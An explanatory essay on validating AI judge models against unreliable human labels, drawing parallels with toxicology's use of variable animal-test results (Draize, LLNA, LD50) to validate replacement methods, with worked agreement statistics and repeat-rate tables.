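# Validating AI judges when the human labels are unreliable, with lessons from toxicology

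## AI judges, human labels and tests meant to replace animals

Developers of AI systems now routinely use an AI model, called a model judge, in place of a person to grade, label or compare the output of another model. To check a judge's accuracy, they usually have people label some of the same items and count how often the judge gives the same label. But people disagree with each other about many of these items, so the count reflects the raters' mistakes as well as the judge's. Toxicologists have a similar problem. They want to replace animal tests with laboratory and computer methods, but they check the new methods against old animal results that would not always be reproduced if the same test were run again.

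Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models judge MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which an expert has said which of two chatbot answers is better. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched the expert on 78.8% of the items where the expert had a preference. If two people always agreed about such pairs, that would mean about one error in five, but if they agreed 80% of the time, the judge would match the expert about as often as a second person would. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench pairs when neither called a tie, and on 63% when ties counted as verdicts. The judge looks close to human next to the 81%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies handle ties differently.

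Comparing a judge's scores with how often human experts agree with each other can reverse which score looks better. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how chatbots reply when a user challenges them, using a judge to label each reply on several dimensions. On the kind of evidence a reply offered, the judge agreed with an expert 79.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 70.0% of the time. On the reply's social stance, agreement was 86.9% between judge and expert and 89.0% between the two experts. Relative to people, the judge therefore did better on evidence, despite its lower score there, though the two experts were compared on only 100 replies and the judge on 320.

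Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also depart from the majority label, so even a person would not score perfectly, and how far short a person falls depends on the task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) add in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no established criterion for deciding whether a score of, say, 0.6 is a pass.

### What a judge does and how developers check it

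In single grading, the judge sees a question and one answer and gives a score or a label such as "toxic". In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. Models often favour the first answer, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Rubric scoring breaks the grade into small pass/fail checks. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, has the judge apply two to four such checks to each response.

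An AI judge can also refer to a solution when grading. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve ten maths questions, then showed it its own solutions while it graded other models' answers. It marked a wrong answer as right in 3 of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 without the solutions.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate an AI judge. Several people rate each item in a small collection, the evaluator combines their ratings into one "gold label" per item, and the judge's score is its rate of agreement with those labels. These labels are the reference standard, the set of judgments or test results used to score a new method. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' memory, is a typical example. At least two people marked each of 300 answers right or wrong, with a third person added where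 needed, and the judge agreed with the majority label 92.67% of the time.

When the reference standard is a majority vote, it doesn't show whether three people agreed on an item or split two to one. Some evaluators therefore also publish how often the human labellers agreed with each other. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, had three people label 1,000 responses. It reports both the AI judges' agreement with the majority and the agreement between each pair of people, which ranged from 90.5% to 93.2%.

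### Rabbits, mice and hazard classes

The Draize test measures eye damage. A technician places 0.1 mL of a liquid, or at most 100 mg of a solid, inside the lower eyelid of an albino rabbit and leaves the other eye untreated as a control. Observers grade the injury to the cornea, the iris and the conjunctiva (the membrane that lines the lids) at 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and follow any damage for up to 21 days to see whether it heals. The current protocol is *In Vivo Eye Irritation/Serious Eye Damage* (2021), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members' regulators share its test guidelines. Laboratories following it start with one rabbit and use up to two more if the first shows no serious damage. The guideline describes the grading of eye responses as "necessarily subjective" and calls for trained observers.

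The outcome is a GHS category, a hazard class in the UN's system for labelling chemicals. Eye Category 1 means serious damage, which OECD's *Reconstructed human Cornea-like Epithelium (RhCE) test method* (2017) defines as tissue damage or serious loss of vision that does not fully reverse within 21 days. Category 2 means irritation that heals, and some regulators divide it into 2A and the milder 2B. Chemicals that fit neither category are classed as No Category.

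The standard animal test for skin allergy is the local lymph node assay (LLNA). A chemical that can cause allergy makes immune cells multiply in the lymph nodes near where it touches the skin. Laboratories apply the chemical to the ears of mice at three or more concentrations, with at least four mice per concentration, and use a radioactive marker to measure cell growth in the nodes. The stimulation index is the growth in treated mice divided by the growth in mice that received only the solvent. OECD's *Test No. 429* classes a chemical as a sensitiser if its index is 3 or more. The EC3 is the concentration that would produce an index of 3, so a lower EC3 means a more potent chemical. The GHS separates strong sensitisers (1A) from weaker ones (1B) at an EC3 of 2%.

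An invented example shows how a continuous measurement becomes a category. Suppose the index is 2 at a concentration of 1% and 4 at 2.5%. A straight line between the points crosses 3 at 1.75%, so the chemical is 1A. If the readings had been 1.7 and 3.5, the line would cross 3 at about 2.1% and the chemical would be 1B.

An alternative method, also called a "new approach methodology" or NAM, is a laboratory or computer method meant to replace a test like these. One example is the cornea-like tissue in the 2017 guideline, which is grown from human cells and used to identify chemicals that need no eye label. Ideally toxicologists would check such a method against a chemical's effects on people, but nobody may injure human eyes to do so. Regulators have classified chemicals from animal results for decades, and they often expect a NAM to perform "equivalent or better" (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues,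 2026, *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*). New animal data are also becoming scarce by design, so toxicologists have to compare NAMs with archived animal results. The OECD guideline allows the rabbit test only as a last resort, and the US Environmental Protection Agency, in its eye irritation framework (EPA, 2024), does not encourage new rabbit tests for new chemicals.

Karmaus and colleagues point out that most animal guideline tests never went through a validation process and that regulators adopted them on historical precedent. They conclude that nobody can expect a new approach methodology (NAM) to be more precise than a repeat of the animal study. A repeat animal study is therefore a benchmark for a NAM, just as a second human rater is for an AI judge.

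### The measures, worked on one set of counts

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human verdicts. Scaled to 1,000 answers, its percentages give these counts:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 612 | 9 | 621 |
| Judge: incorrect | 108 | 271 | 379 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

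With the human verdict as the reference standard and "correct" as the positive label, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Meaning | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of positives the judge finds | 612 / 720 | 85.0% |
| Specificity | Share of negatives the judge finds | 271 / 280 | 96.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (85.0 + 96.8) / 2 | 90.9% |
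| Percent agreement | Share of items with the same label | (612 + 271) / 1,000 | 88.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) | 0.74 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | One minus observed over expected disagreement | 1 − 0.117 / 0.442 | 0.74 |

In toxicology, "positive" usually means hazardous, so a test with low sensitivity passes dangerous chemicals as safe. Balanced accuracy is useful there because hazards can be rare. If 5% of the chemicals in a set are hazardous, a method that called every chemical safe would agree with the reference on 95% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

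Kappa needs an estimate of chance. The human says "correct" 72.0% of the time and the judge 62.1%. Two raters who labelled at random at those rates would both say "correct" on 44.7% of items and both say "incorrect" on 10.6%, which makes 55.3% agreement for nothing. Kappa is the fraction of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this example, the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.883 and the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.553. A kappa of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

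Alpha pools both raters' labels (1,341 "correct" and 659 "incorrect" out of 2,000) and computes how often two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ, which is 44.2% here. It is also more flexible, because it can handle more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales. Norman and colleagues treat the two measures as identical for two raters and unordered labels, but they differ slightly (0.738 and 0.735 in this example).

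Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy treat one rater's labels as the truth. Percent agreement, kappa and alpha would be the same if the judge and the human swapped labels, so they cannot show whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than the human. This judge was much stricter, rejecting 108 answers the human accepted and accepting only 9 the human rejected. The two often disagreed because an answer was right but underspecified. Two people rating these outputs reached a kappa of 0.88, well above the judge's 0.74.

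Chance correction has its own trap, which two invented sets of 100 items bring out:

| | Both "yes" | Only rater 1 "yes" | Only rater 2 "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even labels | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided labels | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examines whether legal citations support the claims they accompany. One set of its human labels has a multi-rater kappa of −0.07 but scores 0.85 on Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most items have the same label. The paper interprets the higher score as genuine agreement. The agreement may be genuine, but a sample in which nearly every item has the same label barely tests whether raters can recognise the other label.

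The MT-Bench judge from the start of this section has 78.8% agreement with the expert but a kappa of only 0.38. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, though ties probably explain much of it. The 78.8% excludes items the expert called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If both numbers came from the same items, chance agreement would have to be about 66%, far more than the one third that balanced win, lose and tie labels would produce.

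Even with a fixed threshold for kappa, we need to know how well humans agree with each other. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with one annotator on 419 of 521 items, a kappa of 0.67, and notes that this is below the commonly used threshold of 0.70. With a single annotator, there is no human–human kappa to compare it with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that this comparison matters. Across 14 replicated text-labelling studies, models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. On the less reliable half of the tasks, most models had an alpha between 0.29 and 0.44 with people, but people averaged only 0.28 among themselves.

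### The same answer twice and the right answer

Reliability means getting the same answer again, whether from the same rater, another rater or a repeat of the test, while validity means getting the right answer. A judge that always chose the first of two answers would be perfectly reliable when rerun on the same items, but its verdicts would be useless. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but the rates at which they chose the answer in one position were 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively, away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

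Agreement between different raters is better evidence than a rater's agreement with itself, but it is still only evidence of reliability, not validity. If the judge and the human raters all tend to prefer a confident answer with a false date in it, they will agree, and the score will rise. No measure of agreement can reveal this shared error. The reverse mistake is to treat an unreliable test as invalid. Karmaus and colleagues warn against that for animal studies, since biology itself varies.

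Toxicology and AI evaluation differ somewhat in what their reference data measure. The Draize test uses a rabbit's eye as a stand-in for a human eye, so its results can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong about people. For a question like "which answer is more helpful?", there is often no separate fact that human judgments could get wrong. The target is then what people think, and the problem is that people disagree.

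### Why two raters differ

Some disagreements come from mistakes the rater would fix on a second look, such as misreading the item or clicking the wrong button. For this reason, *MSI-Bench* included hidden attention checks among its items and excluded two submissions that failed them.

Other disagreements come from unclear instructions or unclear items. Annotators for *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian dataset for testing document search, rated documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant to a query. For a query about an institution's rules of procedure, one reading of "relevant" includes any related act, while a stricter one includes only the rules themselves and counts amendments as partially relevant. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two annotators using the same rubric reached a kappa of 0.74 over 97 items. On the 62 items where both had read exactly the same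 text, they agreed 61 times and kappa was 0.97. The paper does not attribute every other disagreement to differences in the text, but these differences were clearly a large part of the problem.

Two careful people can also read the same comment under the same instructions and disagree about whether it is toxic, because they draw the line in different places or know different contexts. An item is indeterminate if more than one label is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater may see that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable and still have to pick one. Two raters who hold the same view can then give opposite labels.

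The labels alone rarely show which cause explains a disagreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator may have had a broader idea of stigma or understood the guidelines differently. Asking raters to reconsider helps a little. When a person's choice on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. This suggests that many of the disputed pairs had two defensible answers, although a fluent explanation can also persuade people.

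Animal tests also have slips and loose instructions. OECD guidelines deliberately leave laboratories some freedom over choices such as the strain of animal and the solvent. The nearest counterpart to differing views among human labelers is biological variation between animals, together with differences between the observers who grade them.

These causes need different fixes. Adding raters and taking a majority vote will correct slips. It won't fix an ambiguous instruction, because the majority only shows which reading was more common among the raters, and where views really differ, it discards the minority view. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a human–human kappa of only 0.17 on its main label. The plan for its next version is to use fewer labels, rewrite the criteria as conditions a rater can check, and measure human–human kappa before scoring any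 judge. Checkable criteria do seem to help. Three experts grading independently were nearly unanimous on *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks whose rubrics cover computed values, required fields and formatting rules.

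## Repeat studies: how often animal tests give the same answer twice

Toxicologists seldom repeat an animal study to see whether the result holds. Most of what they know about repeatability comes from old records of chemicals that happened to go through the same test more than once. Karmaus and colleagues gathered analyses of such records in a 2026 review. They found about 8,500 papers published from 1990 to April 2023 and screened them down to about 100. Only 27 of these had usable figures on the variability of animal studies that followed a regulatory guideline or came close to one. Where a paper offered several analyses, they took the broadest, such as the one for all animals rather than for males alone. They also ignored minor differences between studies, such as the solvent. Their figures therefore describe the tests as laboratories ran them over several decades, and a careful laboratory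 might get more consistent results today.

### The Draize test, study against study

Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, extracted test results from the files that companies submit to the European Chemicals Agency when they register a substance. For 491 substances with at least two Draize tests and a readable eye category, they worked out how likely each result was, given the result of another test on the same substance:

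| One test gave | Another gave Category 1 | 2A | 2B | No Category | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 73% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 10.4% | 46 |
| Category 2A | 4.2% | 32.9% | 3.5% | 59.4% | 138 |
| Category 2B | 0.2% | 4.0% | 15.5% | 80.2% | 86 |
| No Category | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 93.9% | 400 |

The figures on the diagonal are what the review calls "percent replicable". A finding of serious damage was repeated 73% of the time, and a clean result 94%. After a 2A or 2B result, the most likely outcome of another test was no irritation.

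Each figure is a conditional probability. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, applied the method to poisoning tests and give this formula:

$$P(C_2=j \mid C_1=i)=\frac{n_{(i)j}}{n_{(i)}}$$

To get $n_{(i)}$, take every chemical that at least one study put in category $i$, and count all the studies of those chemicals. Of these studies, $n_{(i)j}$ gave category $j$. The repeat rate is the case where $i = j$.

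This count includes the study that put the chemical in category $i$ to begin with, which can distort the rate in either direction. Suppose two laboratories test one chemical and get 2B and No Category. The only repeat disagreed, but the formula gives 2B a repeat rate of 50%, because one of the two studies was 2B. Now suppose laboratories test two chemicals ten times each. One chemical gets nine 2B results, the other gets one, and the rest are No Category. The formula again gives 50%, because ten of the twenty studies were 2B. But if you picked one of the ten 2B results at random, and then another study of the same chemical, the second study would also be 2B 80% of the time.

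The rates also need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, as kappa does for raters. About three quarters of the registered substances were non-irritants, so a second result drawn at random from the database would match a first result of No Category about 75% of the time. The observed 94% is good but not remarkable by comparison. The 73% for Category 1 is more impressive because Category 1 results are rare.

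### Why mild results rarely repeat

Observers have little to disagree about when a chemical does nothing to the eye. Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, found that most rabbits exposed to non-irritants scored zero for both cornea and iris, well below any threshold. Severe corneal damage is also hard to miss. Mild irritants, by contrast, fall between two category boundaries, and their classification often depends on how red the conjunctiva looks to the observer.

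Rarity lowers the repeat rate further, so a mild category can have a very low repeat rate even when the test seldom errs on harmless chemicals. Suppose a test wrongly finds mild irritation in 5% of non-irritants and misses it in half of mild irritants. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 non-irritants and 50 mild irritants, it would give 75 mild results, 50 of them for non-irritants. If those 75 chemicals were tested again, about 15, or 20%, would get a second mild result, while No Category results would repeat 94% of the time. Those rates are close to what Luechtefeld and colleagues found for 2B and No Category.

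Merging categories helps only if the disagreements are between the categories being merged, and in the Draize table they mostly aren't. With 2A and 2B combined, a 2A result would repeat 36% of the time instead of 33%, and a 2B result 20% instead of 16%. Karmaus and colleagues report that merging raised the rate to as much as 71% or 88%, but those figures come from other data. The 71% is from *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* (Barroso, Pfannenbecker and colleagues, 2016) and appears to be based on seven chemicals. The 88% is from Adriaens and colleagues, who did not compare repeat studies of the same chemical.

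### Redrawing the rabbits

Adriaens and colleagues wanted to know how much a chemical's class depends on which three rabbits a laboratory happens to use. They had 1,860 usable studies from a European register of new chemicals and 274 from databases used to validate alternative methods. They pooled the rabbits exposed to chemicals of the same class, drew three at random, and applied the GHS rules as if the three came from one study. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pool. Because each pool combined rabbits from different studies, the three rabbits representing one simulated chemical could each have received a different substance.

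In the No Category pools, 99.9% of draws stayed in No Category. Among the new chemicals in Category 2, 88.2% of draws kept their class and 11.7% fell to No Category. For Category 1, using the validation databases, 89.2% kept their class and 10.8% fell to Category 2. Almost no draws moved to a more severe class. The review quotes 92.8% for Category 1, but that figure covers only new chemicals that caused severe damage in the first three days. Adriaens and colleagues warn that it does not represent the whole category.

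The errors tend toward milder categories largely because of the GHS rules. One rabbit with any damage left on day 21 is enough for Category 1, and a new draw of three rabbits can easily miss that one. Among liquids in Category 1 only because of lasting damage, 22.2% of draws gave Category 2. For seven of these ten liquids, only one rabbit had lasting damage.

These rates are far higher than those from repeat studies, in large part because redrawing captures differences between animals but not between laboratories. Adriaens and colleagues describe earlier work in which up to 24 laboratories tested the same nine substances, and some rated a material the most irritant while others rated it the least. The main cause seemed to be differences in how observers read the reactions.

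The pools also depend on the original classification. If a mild irritant was classified as No Category by chance, its rabbits joined the No Category pool, where their low scores helped to confirm a mistake that a second laboratory might have caught. The 99.9% therefore reflects how far the scores in that pool lie from the threshold, and is only weak evidence that another laboratory would agree. Adriaens and colleagues treat their error rates as a minimum that regulators should allow for when they set targets for new methods.

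### Skin irritation and hormone tests

The review gives these repeat rates for three other tests that sort chemicals into classes:

| Test | Repeat rate | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit skin irritation, from the most severe class to the mildest | 86%, 64%, 45%, 92% | 425 |
| Uterotrophic test, positive or negative | 74% | 118 |
| Hershberger test, positive or negative | 72% | 25 |

Skin irritation results, like those of the Draize test, are less repeatable in the middle categories, though how much less depends on which records the analyst accepts. Rooney, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay*, collected 2,624 test records on 990 substances and built several data sets, some allowing more deviation from the test guideline than others. An earlier version, *Variability in the Rabbit Skin Irritation Assay* (2020), found that a moderate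 irritant was as likely to come out mild or non-irritant on a retest as moderate again, a lower repeat rate than the 64% in the table. Reducing the outcome to two classes improved the repeat rate, but some of that gain is automatic, since even unrelated results agree more often when there are fewer classes.

The uterotrophic test looks for growth of the uterus in rodents given a chemical that may act like oestrogen, and the Hershberger test looks for effects on tissues that depend on male hormones. If two outcomes are equally common, repeat tests would agree 50% of the time by chance, so agreement rates of 72% and 74% are only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kleinstreuer, Ceger and colleagues (2015), in *A Curated Database of Rodent Uterotrophic Bioactivity*, reviewed 670 articles covering 2,615 uterotrophic tests. The 74% rate is based on only the 458 that could be used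 to measure repeatability.

Across guideline tests, a toxic finding is harder to repeat than a non-toxic one. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports an average balanced accuracy of 81% for a repeat test, based on 350 to 700 chemicals per hazard. The average sensitivity was only 69%, so nearly a third of toxic findings were not reproduced. Together, these averages imply a specificity of about 93%.

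### One LLNA outcome, two repeat rates

The review quotes two analyses of how often the LLNA repeats a finding that a chemical is not a sensitiser. The rate was 52% in the analysis with three classes and 80% in the one with five, although results generally repeat more often when there are fewer classes.

The analysis with the lower rate included every chemical with two or more studies and weighted each study equally. The other included only chemicals with three or more studies, and first assigned each chemical to the class that most of its studies supported.

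Suppose three studies of chemical A give negative, negative and positive, while three studies of chemical B give positive, positive and negative. By majority, A is a non-sensitiser and B is a sensitiser. The negative class then includes only A, and two of its three studies are negative, for a rate of 67%. If the class instead includes every chemical with at least one negative result, it contains both A and B. Only three of their six studies are negative, so the rate falls to 50%.

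The majority method estimates how often a single study agrees with the majority of studies. The other method comes closer to estimating how far to trust one negative result, which is what a toxicologist with a single old study on file needs to know.

The 80% also rests on very few chemicals. It seems to come from the 38 substances, only eight of them non-sensitisers, that Hoffmann used in *LLNA variability* to compare tests across different solvents. Hoffmann found a false-positive rate of 14–20% and a false-negative rate of 4–5%, and more variation when the solvents differed. The false-positive rate was higher than the false-negative rate here, unlike in the redrawn Draize data. This may be because a high reading at any one concentration makes the result positive, so each test has several chances to produce a false positive through random variation.

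Repeat tests look more consistent in registration data. *Analysis of Publically Available Skin Sensitization Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) found that repeat LLNA tests gave the same yes-or-no answer 89% of the time. But only 21% of the registered substances were sensitisers. If the retested substances had the same mix, two unrelated results would agree 67% of the time, and 89% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.67.

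### From hazard classes to doses

The standard measure of acute oral toxicity is the LD50, the single dose that kills half the animals. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues compiled 7,574 results on 2,441 chemicals and found that a repeat study gave the same hazard class only about 60% of the time on average. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's scheme, the two middle classes repeated more often than the extremes, with rates from most to least toxic of 58%, 67%, 80% and 55%.

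The third class, from 500 to 5,000 mg per kg of body weight, holds about 60% of all the results and spans a factor of ten. The fourth class begins at 5,000 mg/kg, and since the researchers discarded values above 10,000 as unrealistic, every exact LD50 in it lies within a factor of two of the boundary. Of the repeats for this class, 45% fell into the third class. The fourth class lacks the chemicals far from any boundary that make other extreme categories, such as the Draize test's No Category, repeat well.

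The doses repeat better than the classes. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues put a margin of 0.24 log units on either side of a chemical's median LD50, which means dividing or multiplying it by about 1.7. An LD50 of 5 mg/kg then has a range of 2.9 to 8.7 mg/kg. That range is modest, but 5 mg/kg is the boundary between the two most toxic GHS categories, so the chemical could be placed in either. Results for some chemicals vary far more. Two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg.

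Single LD50 values still track the median for the same chemical closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.93, although the median includes each of those values. The test can rank chemicals from deadly to nearly harmless fairly well, even though repeat tests often put the same chemical in different classes. This supports the warning by Karmaus and colleagues that a variable test can still be valid.

Results vary more in repeat-dose studies, in which animals receive a chemical over weeks or months. The result is usually the lowest daily dose that produces an effect. The review puts the typical spread at about half a log unit in each direction, a factor of 3.2. If a chemical's average result is 10 mg/kg per day, a single study would typically give a result between 3.2 and 32. If the spread is a standard deviation and the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, about one study in three would fall outside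 that range.

One analysis of 2,724 studies on 563 chemicals found a spread of 0.59 log units, or a factor of 3.9, even after a regression accounted for recorded differences between the studies. Some of the variation comes from the choice of doses, because a study can only report an effect at a dose the laboratory gave.

### Weak points in the records

Companies file registration data to get a product approved for sale, and the files are hard to use as evidence about repeatability. Of the 9,782 Draize study records that Luechtefeld and colleagues found, 2,076 were read-across, meaning the company had borrowed the result from a similar substance. Their software could assign a category with confidence for only 491 of the 1,279 retested substances.

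In their counts, 69 substances have exactly 45 Draize studies each and two more have 90, which together make up about a third of all the studies. This looks more like a family of related substances whose registrants all filed the same set of studies than like extensive retesting, which is how Luechtefeld and colleagues treat it. If those substances were among the 491, a single 2B result in the shared set could account for most of the 86 substances behind the 16% repeat rate. The exact figure for 2B therefore deserves little weight. The dip in the middle is more reliable, since the skin irritation data have it too.

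Duplicates were also a problem in the oral toxicity data. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues usually could not tell whether three identical values for a chemical came from three studies or from one study in three databases, so they kept one copy. This removes agreement between separate studies along with the duplicates, which lowers the 60% figure. Counting the first study as its own repeat raises it, since most of the chemicals had only two or three values. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

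Several of the review's 27 analyses drew on the same databases, so similar figures from two of them are not independent confirmation. Its carcinogenicity rates compare males with females, or rats with mice, rather than repeats of the same experiment. Its replicability of 23% to 78% for genotoxicity tests, which detect damage to genetic material, also appears to be a different quantity, the share of compounds whose repeat results were at least 85% similar. In *Variability and uncertainty of data from genotoxicity test guidelines*, Raitano, Pronk and colleagues (2026) found that repeat results were less than 85% similar for 22% to 77% of compounds, depending on the test. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the review's range.

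Finally, many of the repeats differed in protocol. For example, injecting a chemical makes a positive uterotrophic result more likely than giving it by mouth, so two studies can disagree even if both were done correctly. A laboratory that repeated its own protocol exactly would probably get the same answer more often than these figures suggest. But the guidelines permit much of this variation, and Karmaus and colleagues point out that even when someone can explain a difference between two protocols, it is often unclear which is more relevant to people.

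## Repeat studies: how often people give the same label

Researchers often have several people label the same item, so evidence about repeat labels is much easier to find than evidence about repeat animal tests. Omar and colleagues gathered 20 such datasets to study when a model can replace a human rater. For each dataset they calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the people alone, using 300 items and three randomly drawn labels per item:

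| Dataset | What people judged | Labels | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTS-Preference | More natural of two synthetic voices | 2 | 0.01 |
| T2V-Preference | Better of two generated videos | 2 | 0.04 |
| SOMOS | Quality of synthetic speech | 5 | 0.05 |
| T2I-DPO | Better of two generated images | 2 | 0.12 |
| Vibe-Arena | Better of two web landing pages | 2 | 0.12 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of a chatbot conversation | 3 | 0.20 |
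| EPIC | Irony | 2 | 0.20 |
| MultiPref | Strength of preference between two answers | 5 | 0.28 |
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 3 | 0.28 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 7 | 0.31 |
| 10k-Prompts | Quality of a prompt | 5 | 0.37 |
| Scruples | Moral judgment of an anecdote | 5 | 0.38 |
| FER+ | Facial expression | 8 | 0.51 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech | 3 | 0.53 |
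| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 5 | 0.60 |
| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse | 5 | 0.72 |
| CEBaB | Star rating of a restaurant | 5 | 0.72 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of an image caption | 4 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10H | Object in a small photo | 10 | 0.88 |
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness | 5 | 0.90 |

The number of raters varies widely. The same three people rated every summary in SummEval, four people compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and 123 people each rated all 350 conversations in DICES-350. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item. Its raters read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. According to *VariErr NLI* (2024), which relabelled some of these pairs, the ChaosNLI pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. People would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs.

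Alpha is easier to interpret as a rate of agreement. When people choose between two options and each option wins half the time, two people agree on (1 + alpha)/2 of the items. That is 56% for generated images and barely more than 50% for synthetic voices. The 81% agreement on MT-Bench would correspond to an alpha of about 0.62, but that figure leaves out ties, which probably removes the closest comparisons.

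Alpha may be low because two synthetic voices sound equally good, because listeners have opposite tastes, or because they aren't paying attention. Disagreement is easier to explain in CIFAR-10H because its photos have official labels, which the average person matched 94% of the time. Two people making independent mistakes at that rate would agree on about 88% of photos. An alpha of 0.88 corresponds to about 89% agreement if the ten classes are equally common, so ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all the disagreement.

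### Groups and individuals

Raters with similar backgrounds agreed about safety at most slightly more than raters picked at random. Omar and colleagues split the DICES raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Alpha within the groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for all raters together. If background were the main reason people disagreed, agreement within the groups would have been higher.

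*Who and What?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for text labelling. Much of the variation seems to come from how individuals react to particular items, more than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates item difficulty from steady personal habits, such as strictness, and from patterns in who agrees with whom. In its case study, personal habits and agreement patterns mattered more than ambiguous items.

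But researchers can't distinguish a person's individual reaction to an item from a slip unless they ask the same person to label it again.

### The same person two weeks later

Language processing researchers rarely measure whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers in the field and found only 56 that did. They then ran their own test on four tasks, using 50 items per task that had previously caused high disagreement. Sixteen crowd workers labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart.

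| Task | Two people agree | Same person agrees | Disagreement within a person, as a share of that between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone held the same views. Suppose person $i$ gives an item label $m$ with probability $p_{im}$, and the two rounds are independent. Then, averaged over items and pairs of people,

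$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m (p_{im}-p_{jm})^2$$

where each $D$ is a rate of disagreement. The right-hand side is zero if persons $i$ and $j$ have the same probabilities, so only stable differences between people contribute to it. On these items, such differences explain about a quarter of the disagreement. The other three quarters also appear when you compare people with themselves.

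This probably overstates the inconsistency on typical items, since the researchers chose disputed ones. Some workers may also have changed their minds or paid little attention. But remembering earlier answers would make people look more consistent than they are. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found a similar overall figure for repeat labels of hate speech, with 74.5% self-agreement over a comparable period.

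Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to sort items. An item should be subjective if people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. To check this, two researchers read the items and classified each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks, and their classifications did not predict either kind of agreement, so even trained readers apparently can't tell from an item why people disagree about it.

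### Slips and toss-ups

A person who changes an answer may have made a mistake the first time, or may find both answers reasonable. *VariErr NLI* separates these cases by asking people whether they stand by their labels. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, explaining each label, and later checked their own labels and each other's. Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after people dropped their own labels that they no longer accepted, and 0.69 after they also checked their colleagues' labels.

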